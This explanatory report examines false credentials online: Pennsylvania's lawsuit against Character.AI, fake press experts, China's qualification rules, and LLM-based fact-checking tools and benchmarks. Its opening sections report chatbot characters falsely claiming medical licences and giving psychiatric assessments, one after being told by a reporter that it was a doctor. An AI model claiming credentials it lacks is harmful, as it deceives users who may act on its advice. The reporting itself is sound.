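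Nobody may have intended this lie. The user who created Emilie may have wanted a character for role-play, and the language model supplied a license number when asked because a psychiatrist would normally have one. In a statement about their own characters, the developers of Kindroid, a similar service, wrote that a model playing a physician produces plausible output to match the role and "does not, and cannot, query the Pennsylvania medical board's actual registry".

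A false licence number from a human stranger suggests dishonesty, but one from a chatbot is little evidence of anyone's motives. The chatbot's false number still matters to a user who believes it and follows the advice that comes with it.

The state's case doesn't depend on intent. It relies on a section of Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act that makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or attempt to offer to, without a valid licence. A court can order a halt without proof that anyone was harmed. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced the suit on 5 May and said it was seeking a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues. It called the suit the first of its kind announced by an American governor. The investigation came from a 12-member task force that the Department of State set up to look into unlicensed practice by chatbots. The department also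 set up a form and a hotline for public complaints.

Character.AI declined to discuss the litigation, but its spokesperson outlined a defence in Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), saying that the characters are fictional and that users create them for entertainment. According to the spokesperson, every chat carries a disclaimer that the character isn't a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction, and further disclaimers warn against relying on characters for professional advice.

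A chatbot playing a doctor can ask users about their own symptoms and assess them, which an actor playing a doctor on television doesn't do. The comparison is still a serious argument for treating the chatbot's character as fiction, since nobody would prosecute the actor. But the character contradicts the disclaimer within the same conversation, and some users may believe the character. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told the news organisation Spotlight PA that she wasn't convinced such disclaimers get through to users.

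Other services have the same problem. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, describes a Spotlight PA test that followed the state's method. The reporters used articles and message boards to pick ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. They chose an existing doctor character, or created one where necessary, then listed symptoms, asked for a diagnosis and asked about its credentials. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna", a character with more than 1,300 followers, gave the number "12345".

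The test shows that these services can produce false licences on request, but not how often users receive one. The reporters asked for the licence numbers, and in one case they had to prompt further. A Replika character first replied that it couldn't give medical advice and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor.

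Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini didn't claim to be licensed, so the behaviour is avoidable. A company that runs chatbots knows that its characters are software and hold no medical licence, so it can block every such claim without looking up a licence number in a register.

Pennsylvania's case was still unresolved when Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against an American company, but the law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulations, so the filing doesn't have to stop this one. News coverage up to early December mentions no ruling on the injunction.

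The bankruptcy let other states raise the same issue. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 state attorneys general submitted their concerns to the court, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They want any buyer to accept conditions that include removing characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or attorneys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states had negotiated with the company over such terms before the bankruptcy but hadn't reached an agreement. Their filing reserves the right to object to a sale but doesn't itself bind a buyer. In early December, Character.AI announced that a bidder had won the platform at auction, subject to the court's approval, and that the service would keep running.

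### Experts who don't seem to exist

In the British press, people have invented experts for money. Public relations firms send newspapers ready-made advice from an "expert" at a client's company. If a newspaper prints it with a link to the client's website, the link helps the site rise in search results. This works even when the expert is invented, as long as a journalist in a hurry doesn't notice.

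The trade magazine Press Gazette has investigated the practice for some time. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) lists more than 50 apparently non-existent experts who had appeared more than 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and online titles. The list leaves out real people who lack the knowledge they claim. Press Gazette tried to contact every brand on it and invites anyone who thinks an entry is unfair to object.

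One entry is a psychiatrist who worked for a website selling sex toys and was quoted dozens of times. Checking the doctors' register might have caught this one, since psychiatrists must be on it to practise in Britain. More than 20 of the experts came from three related companies, MyJobQuote, PriceYourJob and HomeHow, and advised on subjects such as interior design and gardening, which have no register and in which anyone may call themselves an expert. Waugh relied on weaker signs. These experts had no social media accounts or LinkedIn profiles and, though supposedly in business, offered no way to book their services.

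A month later Press Gazette tried to measure how common such experts were. Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, examined 250 articles that quoted experts, 50 each from the Sun, the Daily Express, the Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Daily Star. In 24 of them, or 9.6%, the expert didn't exist, couldn't be traced online or wasn't named.

Press Gazette chose these five titles because its earlier research had found fake experts in all of them. For each title, it took the 50 most recent stories that matched searches such as "expert warns" and "expert recommends", a headline style that suits PR material. The resulting figure is therefore not an estimate for the British press as a whole. Other newspapers, and other kinds of article in the same newspapers, may have a much lower rate.

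The 24 cases also combine different problems. An unnamed expert may be real, and so may one with no trace online. The share of experts known to be invented is therefore lower than 9.6%, though Waugh and Ponsford don't say by how much.

The count was apparently 25 at first. One line of the article still refers to 25 articles, and the totals for each newspaper (nine in the Mirror, seven each in the Sun and the Mail, two in the Express) add up to 25.

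After publication, Press Gazette removed one expert from its list, a relationships expert for Illicit Encounters, a dating site for married people. She had been quoted in dozens of stories. The photograph printed with one of them also appeared online under the names of two pornographic actresses, which made her look invented. When Press Gazette phoned the company, it learned that a member of the PR staff was behind the comments. The company later said that it hadn't supplied the photograph and that the expert had 14 years of experience in the business. The photograph was poor evidence of whether she existed, because a newspaper can attach the wrong picture to a real person.

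This investigation was partly automated. NeoMam Studios, an agency that campaigns against deceptive PR, used data tools to find the stories and put them together with information from company websites and LinkedIn profiles. Press Gazette used Pangram to estimate whether AI had written the texts and Identifai to estimate whether AI had generated the portraits.

Neither tool can show that a person doesn't exist, because real people also publish AI-written articles and use AI-generated portraits. One Mirror story quoted an unnamed "pilot" on the best time to book a flight, and Pangram classified the whole article as AI-generated. That is a good reason to doubt that the pilot exists, but the PR company could have interviewed a real one and had AI write up the answers.

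The detectors had marked the portrait and blog posts of a prolific travel writer at the travel company Global Work and Travel as AI-generated. When Press Gazette asked about her, the company admitted that she wasn't real and described her as an "editorial byline" for the expertise of its staff. This admission was the firmest result, but getting it took a person's time and depended on the company answering truthfully.

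A larger group of experts are real people but have no evident expertise in the subjects they discuss. Waugh and Ponsford found "many more" stories featuring such experts than the 24, but didn't count them. In one, an e-commerce specialist at a carpet company gave advice on pest control. In others, the head of a discount coupon website gave advice on personal finance.

The most troubling example is a widely quoted "gut health expert" who told readers when to see a doctor. This person appears to run an online shop and lists change management and healthcare management as areas of expertise on LinkedIn. Press Gazette asked for evidence of qualifications and got no reply. A checker could not use a register to disprove the title, because "gut health expert" has no legal definition. If the person never claimed to be a doctor, every statement in the profile may be true.

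The Sun deleted five of the seven articles that Press Gazette had flagged but, like the Daily Mail, declined to comment. Reach, which publishes the Mirror, said that it was searching its archive for fake experts and that many of the examples dated from before it introduced stricter rules. It has set up a directory of trusted PR agencies and is considering blocking all email from some of the others. Approving an agency takes less work than checking each expert, but it fails when the agency itself passes on fabricated material, and Reach said that agencies it had previously trusted had recently sent fake quotes.

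Services that connect journalists with experts can check people before they are quoted. Pressflow, one such service, told Waugh that it had rejected 25 of 37 applicants in a single surge because it doubted they were genuine. It has since added software that flags pitches that seem automated, AI-written or irrelevant to the journalist's request, and it deactivates the accounts that sent them. The software looks for signs of mass production, so a fake expert with a carefully written pitch has a better chance of getting through.

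### China's rules on qualifications

China requires platforms to check the qualifications of people who post about certain subjects. In October 2025, many English-language news outlets reported that influencers there now needed a university degree to discuss medicine, law, finance or education. Two earlier texts from Chinese regulators require checks of this kind, but neither requires a degree.

The first is a code of conduct for live-streamers, which the broadcasting regulator and the culture ministry issued in June 2022. Streamers who cover topics that demand a high level of expertise, such as health care, finance, law and education, must hold the relevant professional qualification and report it to the platform, which must review it and keep a record.

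The second is a July 2023 notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, about accounts that individuals and small teams run as their own media outlets. If such an account produces content on finance, education, health care or the justice system, the platform must strictly verify its credentials, name them on the account's page and add a label for the field. The notice mentions both professional qualifications and professional background, so it may allow proof other than a degree. If an account has no verified qualification, or its qualification has expired, the platform must suspend it from publishing in that field.

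The case for these rules is that they stop impostors before they gain an audience. If checks come later, the man with the herbal drink can sell to thousands of people before anyone looks him up in the register. Outside checkers also can't link an account to a person and that person to a licence, but a platform can, because Chinese law makes users register with their real identity. The platform also doesn't have to decide whether any medical claim is true.

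The main objection is that the rules restrict far more than false credentials. A patient who describes a drug's side effects, or a journalist who investigates a bank, may be right without any qualification in the field. Platforms that fear punishment have reason to silence them if there is any doubt. The state also controls the licences, so it can take away a critic's permission to speak on a subject along with the right to practise.

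A licence doesn't protect its holder from censorship. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a qualified eye doctor, in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new virus. A licence also doesn't make a statement true. A qualified cardiologist who leaves out the deaths in a trial's placebo group would still be allowed to post.

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, the highest US military decoration, and was convicted under a law against such lies. The US Supreme Court struck down the law in 2012. As one reason, the lead opinion, which four of the nine justices supported, suggested that the government could protect the medal in a less restrictive way, by putting a list of recipients online for anyone to search.

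Pennsylvania's suit falls between these two positions. The state objects to a chatbot that claims a licence while offering a psychiatric assessment, but its law leaves unlicensed people free to write about depression. A platform could similarly verify only the people who claim a qualification. That would have stopped the man with the herbal drink from using his invented licence number, but it would not have affected the gut health expert.

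## Checking claims against the open web with language models

Suppose a man claims that he is a licensed doctor and that his herbal drink cures diabetes. A program can settle the first claim by checking the licensing board's register. There is no register of what herbal drinks do, so to check the second claim the program has to find evidence, weigh the sources against each other and judge whether they are enough for a verdict.

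In a licence check, the licensing board has already examined the evidence and recorded the result in its register. A single search of the open web may return a seller's page, a newspaper article, a trial with 20 patients and a review of many trials, and these may disagree. Finding nothing also proves little, because the web isn't a complete register of anything.

### An open-web check, step by step

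*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) describes SkillCheck, a system that builds on DEFAME. In DEFAME, a language model plans a search, reads the results and decides whether to search again before it gives a verdict. SkillCheck adds written instructions based on the published guidelines of AFP's fact-checkers. The instructions are split into files, and the model loads only the files it needs at each step.

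Suppose someone writes, "Doctors in India tested bitter melon tea on 60 diabetics. It cured them all." The first step is to split the text into claims that make sense alone. "It cured them all" can't be searched, so the model has to rewrite it as "bitter melon tea cured all 60 diabetics in an Indian trial". That the trial took place is a separate claim.

The model then writes search queries. The post's own wording makes a poor query because it mostly returns pages that sell the tea. Researchers are more likely to call the plant *Momordica charantia*, so a good query uses that name and specifies trials or reviews of trials.

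In SkillCheck's main test, the software then picks the five passages closest in meaning to each query. A close match can still be unreliable, since a page that copies the man's claim word for word would rank very high. One of the instruction files therefore covers the credibility of sources, and another covers whether they are independent, because ten websites that repeat one press release should count as one source.

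The position of the evidence in the text a model reads can also change its verdict. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) placed the relevant passages at different points in a long text that was otherwise about llamas. On one set of claims, the small model Qwen3-8B was right 80% of the time when the evidence came first and 55% when it came in the middle. Guessing would have given 50%. A larger model from the same family fell only from 80% to 76%, so this weakness may matter less in today's best models.

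The model must then judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a system in which one model searched the web and X, and a second decided whether a post needed a correction. It dropped 29.0% of the posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone, and another 6.9% because the evidence was insufficient.

Language models sometimes give a verdict on a claim without evidence to support it. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models judge a claim and cite the sentences that supported the verdict, then deleted those sentences and asked again. The models often kept the verdict and cited something irrelevant, or nothing. Some of these verdicts may have been justified, because another sentence in the document could still have supported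 them. But the models also relied on what they had learned in training, which can confirm that Queen is a British band, one of the test claims, but doesn't cover something that happened yesterday.

Finally, the system gives a verdict and a justification. SkillCheck labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", with a fourth label for claims that cherry-pick evidence or on which the evidence conflicts. For the tea, it might find a review that found the existing trials too small to show a benefit, but no trace of the Indian trial. The verdict on the trial should then be "not enough information". The claim that the tea cures diabetes would be unsupported, which is weaker than refuted.

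### How often the verdicts are right

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated since 2007. Each model had to match PolitiFact's rating, choosing from six options that run from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it didn't have enough information. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 2.0, Meta's Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

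The study scores models by macro F1. For a single rating, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of it that were correct, and recall (R) is the share of claims with that rating that the model identified. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.17 if the ratings are equally common.

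Without search, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, to roughly 0.77. But the Gemini models did worse with search, and they almost never cited a web page.

DeVerna and colleagues got the best results with a method they call curated context. They summarised PolitiFact's own articles, stored the summaries in a database, and gave each model the few most similar to the claim. With these summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90. Across all models, the score rose by 233% on average.

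DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information and can reason well enough once they have it. Their experiment doesn't show this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the models received six summaries, these included the one about the claim itself 98% of the time, so a model could score well by copying the rating. Web search gave GPT-4o a similar advantage, since 46% of its answers with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim. The results are good evidence that a model can match a claim to an existing fact-check, which is useful because false claims often return, but weak evidence that it can check a new claim.

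The low scores without search are also hard to interpret because a model that answers "False" where PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" gets no credit, although few readers would call that a serious error. An earlier study that reduced the ratings to true and false found that even GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that nearly 99% of the sources the GPT models chose had a good credibility rating from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. The sources also leaned left, but the study measured this by which party's supporters had shared each site on Twitter, not by what the sites published.

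Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested whether these systems still work on a different kind of claim. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, they ran nine methods on four sets of claims. The methods ranged from random guessing to the two best systems from a 2025 competition.

No method was best on every set of claims. The competition's runner-up, SANCTUARY, reached a macro F1 of 0.70 on scientific claims written by experts but only 0.31 on climate claims from social media. On the climate claims, the two most accurate methods were given only the claim, without evidence, and were right about 62% of the time. This suggests that many of those claims can be judged from their wording alone, and that bad evidence can be worse than none. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the evidence the systems had found with evidence chosen by people, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage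 points.

This comparison tested two versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024, and the competition allowed entrants only one minute per claim on modest hardware, so the scores are out of date. The change in rankings is still a good reason to doubt any single accuracy figure for "AI fact-checking".

SkillCheck's results cover newer models. Chen and colleagues tested SkillCheck on 491 claims from AVeriTeC, a public dataset of real claims that fact-checkers had examined. Each claim comes with web documents, most of them irrelevant.

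| Model | Accuracy without AFP's guidelines | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.9% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% |

With this many claims, each figure is uncertain by about four points either way, so the differences between the models are small by comparison. Most of the gain came from using the guidelines during the search, which fits Usmanova and colleagues' finding that the search is the weak step. Macro F1 stayed near 0.5, so the system handled some verdicts much worse than others.

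DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 are recent but small, cheap models. The leading models of December 2026 are much better at long searches, so an accuracy of about three in four probably understates how accurate open-web checks can now be.

### Test claims that models have already seen

A better score on AVeriTeC would be hard to interpret because the dataset's claims and verdicts have been online since 2023, and a model trained after that may reproduce answers from its training data.

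*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that adds new claims every quarter, since models may remember older ones from their training data. Models did worse on claims published after their training data ended, as one would expect if memory had helped with the older ones. Newer claims could also be harder for other reasons, such as having fewer pages written about them.

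VeriTaS contains 25,000 claims in 54 languages, including claims made with images and videos. Software collects articles from 104 fact-checking organisations, finds the original posts and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. Four language models then read the fact-checker's article and convert its rating into separate scores, from −1 to +1, for whether an image is authentic, whether it appears in the right context, whether the claim is true and whether it omits something crucial. A system tested on VeriTaS is penalised much more for judging a false claim to be true than for being slightly off.

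Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, and only about 0.3% of the collected articles covered claims with nothing wrong. To balance the test, Rothermel and colleagues used language models to write corrected versions of the false claims. They removed corrections that nobody would plausibly share, but a system could still learn to recognise the style of those that remained.

A model can't have memorized fact-checks of new claims, but it could still find them with a web search. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in a smaller test on 199 claims by limiting the search to pages published before each claim. SkillCheck still outperformed the version without guidelines.

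### OpenErrata

In February 2026, a developer who writes as lc released OpenErrata, a browser extension that underlines factual errors in the articles its users read. lc announced it on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers interested in AI, and tried it on articles from LessWrong and the newsletter platform Substack.

The OpenErrata extension sends the full text of an article to an OpenAI model, which picks out claims, searches the web and returns a correction for each passage it considers wrong. lc chose not to split the text into claims first because the meaning of a sentence often depends on the paragraphs around it. The user pays for the check through an OpenAI account. OpenErrata then saves the result and shows it to every later user who opens the article, including those without an account.

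lc told the model to be conservative. According to ZeroPath's *OpenErrata*, the extension's page in the Chrome store, it flags only claims with concrete evidence against them and leaves disputed claims and jokes alone. Anyone can inspect the instructions, reasoning and sources behind a correction. If it finds no error, the extension shows nothing.

Some corrections were right. lc posted one as a comment on an article about Japan, and the article was corrected. A LessWrong user reported that, within five minutes of being installed, the extension had caught an apparent error they had already half believed.

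The same user later saw OpenErrata make what they called a big mistake and then "a really dumb mistake". An article said that a genetics study had come out "earlier this month". OpenErrata flagged the phrase because it dated the study to 12 November 2025 and the article to 16 January 2026. The article was actually from 3 December, and lc suspected a bug in how the extension reads dates from web pages. Strictly speaking, the phrase was still wrong, since the study came out in November, but not for the reason OpenErrata gave.

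Other mistakes came from missing context. The checking model disputed a sentence in an article about an experiment on an AI model, but the author explained that the evidence was in a chart just below the sentence, which the checking model apparently couldn't see. Another correction to the article on Japan concerned land that heirs don't want, but a critic pointed out that the article's next sentence already covered the objection.

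Some corrections were accurate but trivial. In one of lc's own articles, OpenErrata flagged "almost one year" because the true interval was about eight months. A reader called this "borderline pedantry".

When lc deleted the saved corrections and ran the check again, it often found real errors that it had missed the first time. Comparing two runs can give a rough idea of how many errors a single run misses. Suppose the first run finds four errors and the second finds three, two of which the first had also found. If the first run caught about two-thirds of all the errors, as it did of the second run's, there are about six in total. The true total is probably higher, because both runs tend to find the easy errors. OpenErrata saves the first result for everyone, so later readers normally see only the errors that one run caught.

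The critic's main objection was that the tool shifts work onto authors. lc had posted one of the corrections publicly under an article by a writer called GeneSmith and asked whether it was accurate, and GeneSmith replied that it wasn't. The critic argued that a public comment like this takes almost no effort to produce but forces an author to answer or appear to ignore valid criticism. If many people used the tool this way, the critic expected authors to start blocking them, as some software projects and magazines have already stopped accepting outside contributions.

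lc replied that the comment was a question, not an accusation, and that it came from testing a product that was five days old. When the critic suspected that the published examples were better than average, lc answered that they were the first ones after the release and that earlier results "had the same hit rate". lc didn't give the rate, but pointed to a public interface through which anyone can draw a random sample.

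The critic has the stronger argument about the comment, because GeneSmith had to check the correction however politely lc phrased it. But OpenErrata doesn't normally post comments. It shows its underlining only to people who have installed it, so authors avoid a public challenge but may never learn of a false correction. Users suggested letting readers vote on corrections and hiding those that others reject. Another proposal would let authors appeal by arguing with the AI. Both would reduce the number of false corrections readers see, but an appeal would still take up the author's time.

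### AI-written Community Notes

Since September 2025, X has let approved outside developers run AI programs that propose corrections through Community Notes. The public sees an AI-written note only after human raters approve it, and it needs the same support from across the political spectrum as a human-written one.

Li and Bakker ran their system on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, politically moderate raters rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The advantage shrank among raters further to the left or right, and it shrank more steeply on the right.

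Even so, X showed only 13.1% of the AI notes to the public, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. AI writers started later because X offers them a post only after enough users have questioned it. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first and collected more ratings, which helps a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

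These ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is true. Raters who disliked a note could say why, and they marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%, a difference that could be due to chance). They were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary than a human one, often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and only 8.9% of human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. This is very different from Li and Bakker's result, probably mostly because of how the posts were chosen. Human volunteers can write about any post, including those that hardly anyone sees or rates, while AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned. Li and Bakker's comparison is better evidence about the quality of the notes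 because both kinds were written about the same posts.

By June 2026 one AI writer produced more than half of the notes that X displayed. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, credit it with 52% of them. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs both the writer and the Community Notes programme, so they have an interest in its success. Their paper does describe in detail how much the system throws away. In four weeks, the largest of X's lists supplied 682,889 posts:

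| Stage | Posts left |
|---|---|
| A filter predicts that a note could succeed | 116,649 |
| The AI drafts a note | 76,787 |
| The draft passes further checks and goes to raters | 8,981 |
| Raters approve the note and X displays it | 946 |

One check compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, so a note about a misused photograph has to link to that exact photograph. But several filters predict whether raters will like a note, and the developers trained one of the two writing models on what people had found helpful. As a result, a true correction that one political side dislikes may never reach the raters.

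People still write notes on posts that the AI doesn't. Of the posts with a displayed note, 30% had no AI note, and Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do best on topics that change quickly. Indicator objects that a programme meant to give users a voice now depends on a few people who run bots, and that the bots' settings determine which languages and topics get notes.

### Asking Grok

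Grok usually answers a user's question about a post on X within seconds, and no rater has to approve the answer. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such questions from January and February 2026. Only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts in their main sample displayed a Community Note. *Asking Grok* (2026), which covers requests of every kind, found that volunteers had written a note on just 4.9% of the posts people asked about.

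When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts as true. If Grok is right, people doubt true posts about as often as false ones. A chatbot has an advantage here because it can confirm that a post is accurate, while Community Notes can't display a note that does so. As a check, Wack and Warren gave Perplexity a sample of the posts, and it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because two chatbots that read the same web pages can make the same mistake.

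Comparisons with people are more informative. In the latest version of the study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which Wack and Warren summarise, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, close to the 59.3% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. An earlier version, *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts and found a wider gap, with 54.5% agreement for Grok and 64.0% among the fact-checkers. The newer figures are for Grok-3, a 2025 model.

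Readers often can't trace how Grok reached its verdict. Only 30.4% of the answers in Wack and Warren's data named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest gave no evidence. A wrong answer from a register is easier to catch because anyone can repeat the search.

### When no record exists yet

On 29 July 2024, a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in the north of England. Within hours, posts on X named the attacker as "Ali Al-Shakati" and said he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat the year before. Channel3 Now, a website that looked like a news outlet, also published the name. The name was false but spread widely before a riot broke out near a Southport mosque the next evening.

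At first, an open-web check could not have shown that the name was false. The police had arrested someone but hadn't said who, and British police rarely name suspects before charging them. A search for the name would have found only the posts and Channel3 Now. A program that counted them as separate sources might have confirmed the claim, and [people can create such pages to get a lie confirmed]. The right result was "no record", which doesn't justify flagging the claim. A careful system could still have told readers that the police hadn't named anyone and that every mention led back to social media.

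The claim that the suspect had recently arrived by boat could be checked sooner than the name. That evening the police said that he was 17 and had been born in Cardiff, which was hard to reconcile with that claim. The next day they said that the name was wrong, and from then on anyone searching the web could have refuted it in seconds. On 1 August a judge allowed the media to publish the real name, Axel Rudakubana.

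AI writers were not yet proposing Community Notes in 2024, and today's would also have had to wait for a source to cite. They are faster than the programme used to be. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes used to appear after about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened. In June 2026, a tenth of the posts on X's largest list for AI writers reached it within nine minutes, though half took more than three hours.

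The benchmarks provide little evidence about breaking news. DeVerna and colleagues didn't test it, and most of the claims they used had been public for years. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes what Grok had to check in June 2025, when AI-generated videos of strikes and recycled footage from older wars flooded X. A system can sometimes expose recycled footage by finding the original, but a newly generated video has no original, so checking it has to wait until someone reports from the place it supposedly shows.

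## What one false claim says about the rest

If an open-web check can't settle whether the herbal drink cures diabetes, the seller's false claim about his licence may be the best evidence readers have. How much it should count against the drink depends on what it shows about the seller.

### Carelessness, deception and larger operations

A false claim might show that its author is careless, that the author is deceiving people, or that the text is part of an operation in which the same people run several accounts. These conclusions need different evidence. An invented reference in a scientific paper is strong evidence of carelessness, because an author who had tried to open the source would have noticed that it didn't exist. It is much weaker evidence of deception, because language models also invent references for authors who don't intend to mislead anyone.

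A false claim to hold a medical licence is clearer evidence of deception, since few people wrongly believe that they are doctors. But it does not show that the person's other claims are lies. The man may sincerely but wrongly believe that his drink cures diabetes, and have invented the licence because nobody listened to him without one.

A false claim can be evidence of a larger operation if many accounts make it, but on a single account it is almost no evidence of one. If ten accounts give the same nonexistent six-digit licence number, chance is a poor explanation, because there are a million such numbers. (A number like "12345", which one chatbot "doctor" gave to reporters, is an exception, since strangers could easily choose it independently.) Even then, the accounts may have nothing in common except a template that ten people copied. To show that one group runs them all, an investigator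 needs other evidence, such as shared logins or payments.

### "False in one thing, false in everything"

Lawyers have argued about this inference for more than three centuries, under the Latin maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). In the late seventeenth century, English courts treated it as binding, so a witness who lied once in testimony counted as unreliable throughout. By the early nineteenth century, judges told juries they could draw this conclusion but didn't have to. Lord Ellenborough, a senior English judge, explained in 1809 that someone who has sworn falsely about one fact may still "feel the obligation of an oath" later.

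American courts differ on the maxim, and those that keep it usually apply it only to deliberate falsehoods about something that matters to the case. In many courts, the jury may still believe the rest of the witness's testimony. At O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, Judge Lance Ito told the jury to distrust the other testimony of any witness who had deliberately lied about something material.

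The judge Richard Posner went further in a 2007 asylum case, calling the maxim a "discredited doctrine" based on "primitive psychology". The immigration judge had disbelieved an asylum seeker over what Posner's court saw as innocent mistakes and harmless exaggerations. Posner argued that witnesses misspeak all the time, and that few trials could reach a judgment if every slip discredited the rest of the testimony. But he accepted in the same opinion that some slips do show that a witness is a liar. Another federal appeals court held in 2013 that immigration judges may count a lack of credibility on one claim against a person's other claims.

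The requirement that the falsehood be deliberate is difficult to apply online because a program can't question anyone about a licence number missing from the register the way a court can question a witness about a wrong date. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore made the more basic objection that the maxim only describes what jurors may do anyway and doesn't help them decide how much to distrust a witness.

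### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, the share of deceivers in the group. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the sign appears among deceivers than among others.

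In a hypothetical group of 1,000 accounts that give health advice, 50 deliberately mislead people about health. The odds that a given account is deceptive are therefore 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Suppose 20% of the deceptive accounts and 1% of the others claim a false credential. That 1% might include a nurse who forgot to renew a licence, or a believer in herbal medicine who exaggerates a qualification but sincerely believes the advice.

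The likelihood ratio is 20% divided by 1%, which is 20. Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 20 gives 20 to 19, or a probability of 20/39. When a perfect check finds a false credential, the probability that the account is deceptive about health therefore rises from 5% to about 51%. Nearly half the accounts it flags still aren't deceptive in this way.

Real checks also make mistakes. Suppose the program wrongly flags 2% of the accounts that have no false credential, perhaps because a doctor has changed her name. The table gives the expected number of accounts of each kind, so some numbers are fractions.

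| Result of the check | Deceptive accounts (50) | Other accounts (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged for a false credential | 10 | 9.5 |
| Flagged by mistake | 0.8 | 18.8 |
| Not flagged | 39.2 | 921.7 |

The program now flags about 39 accounts, of which 10.8 are deceptive, so a flagged account has about a 28% chance of being deceptive. The program's 2% error rate applies to so many accounts that its errors cause half of all flags, and each of these errors may harm an honest person.

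Passing the check is weak evidence of honesty in either case. About 4% of unflagged accounts are deceptive, compared with 5% of all accounts, because four in five deceivers in this example never claim a false credential. Some may give no credential at all, and a lack of checkable detail can itself be a warning sign.

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the check. With a perfect check and the same likelihood ratio of 20, a flagged account would have a 9% probability of being deceptive in a group where 5 accounts in 1,000 are deceptive, and a 90% probability in a group where 300 in 1,000 are. A platform that attaches the same warning to every failed licence check would therefore warn too strongly in a nurses' forum and too weakly among sellers of miracle cures.

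The likelihood ratio also varies with the kind of claim. Honest authors often get details of a reference wrong. If 40% of deceivers and 30% of others had a wrong page number somewhere, the ratio would be 1.33, and finding one would raise the probability of deception only from 5% to 6.6%. Courts set aside trivial inconsistencies for a similar reason.

When an account fails two checks, the ratios can be multiplied only if, within each group, failing one check doesn't make failing the other more likely. Two ratios of 20 would then give odds of 400 to 19, or a probability of 95%. But a name change might cause a real doctor to fail both the licence check and the degree check. An impostor who invents a licence will probably also invent a medical school, so the second false claim adds little evidence to the first.

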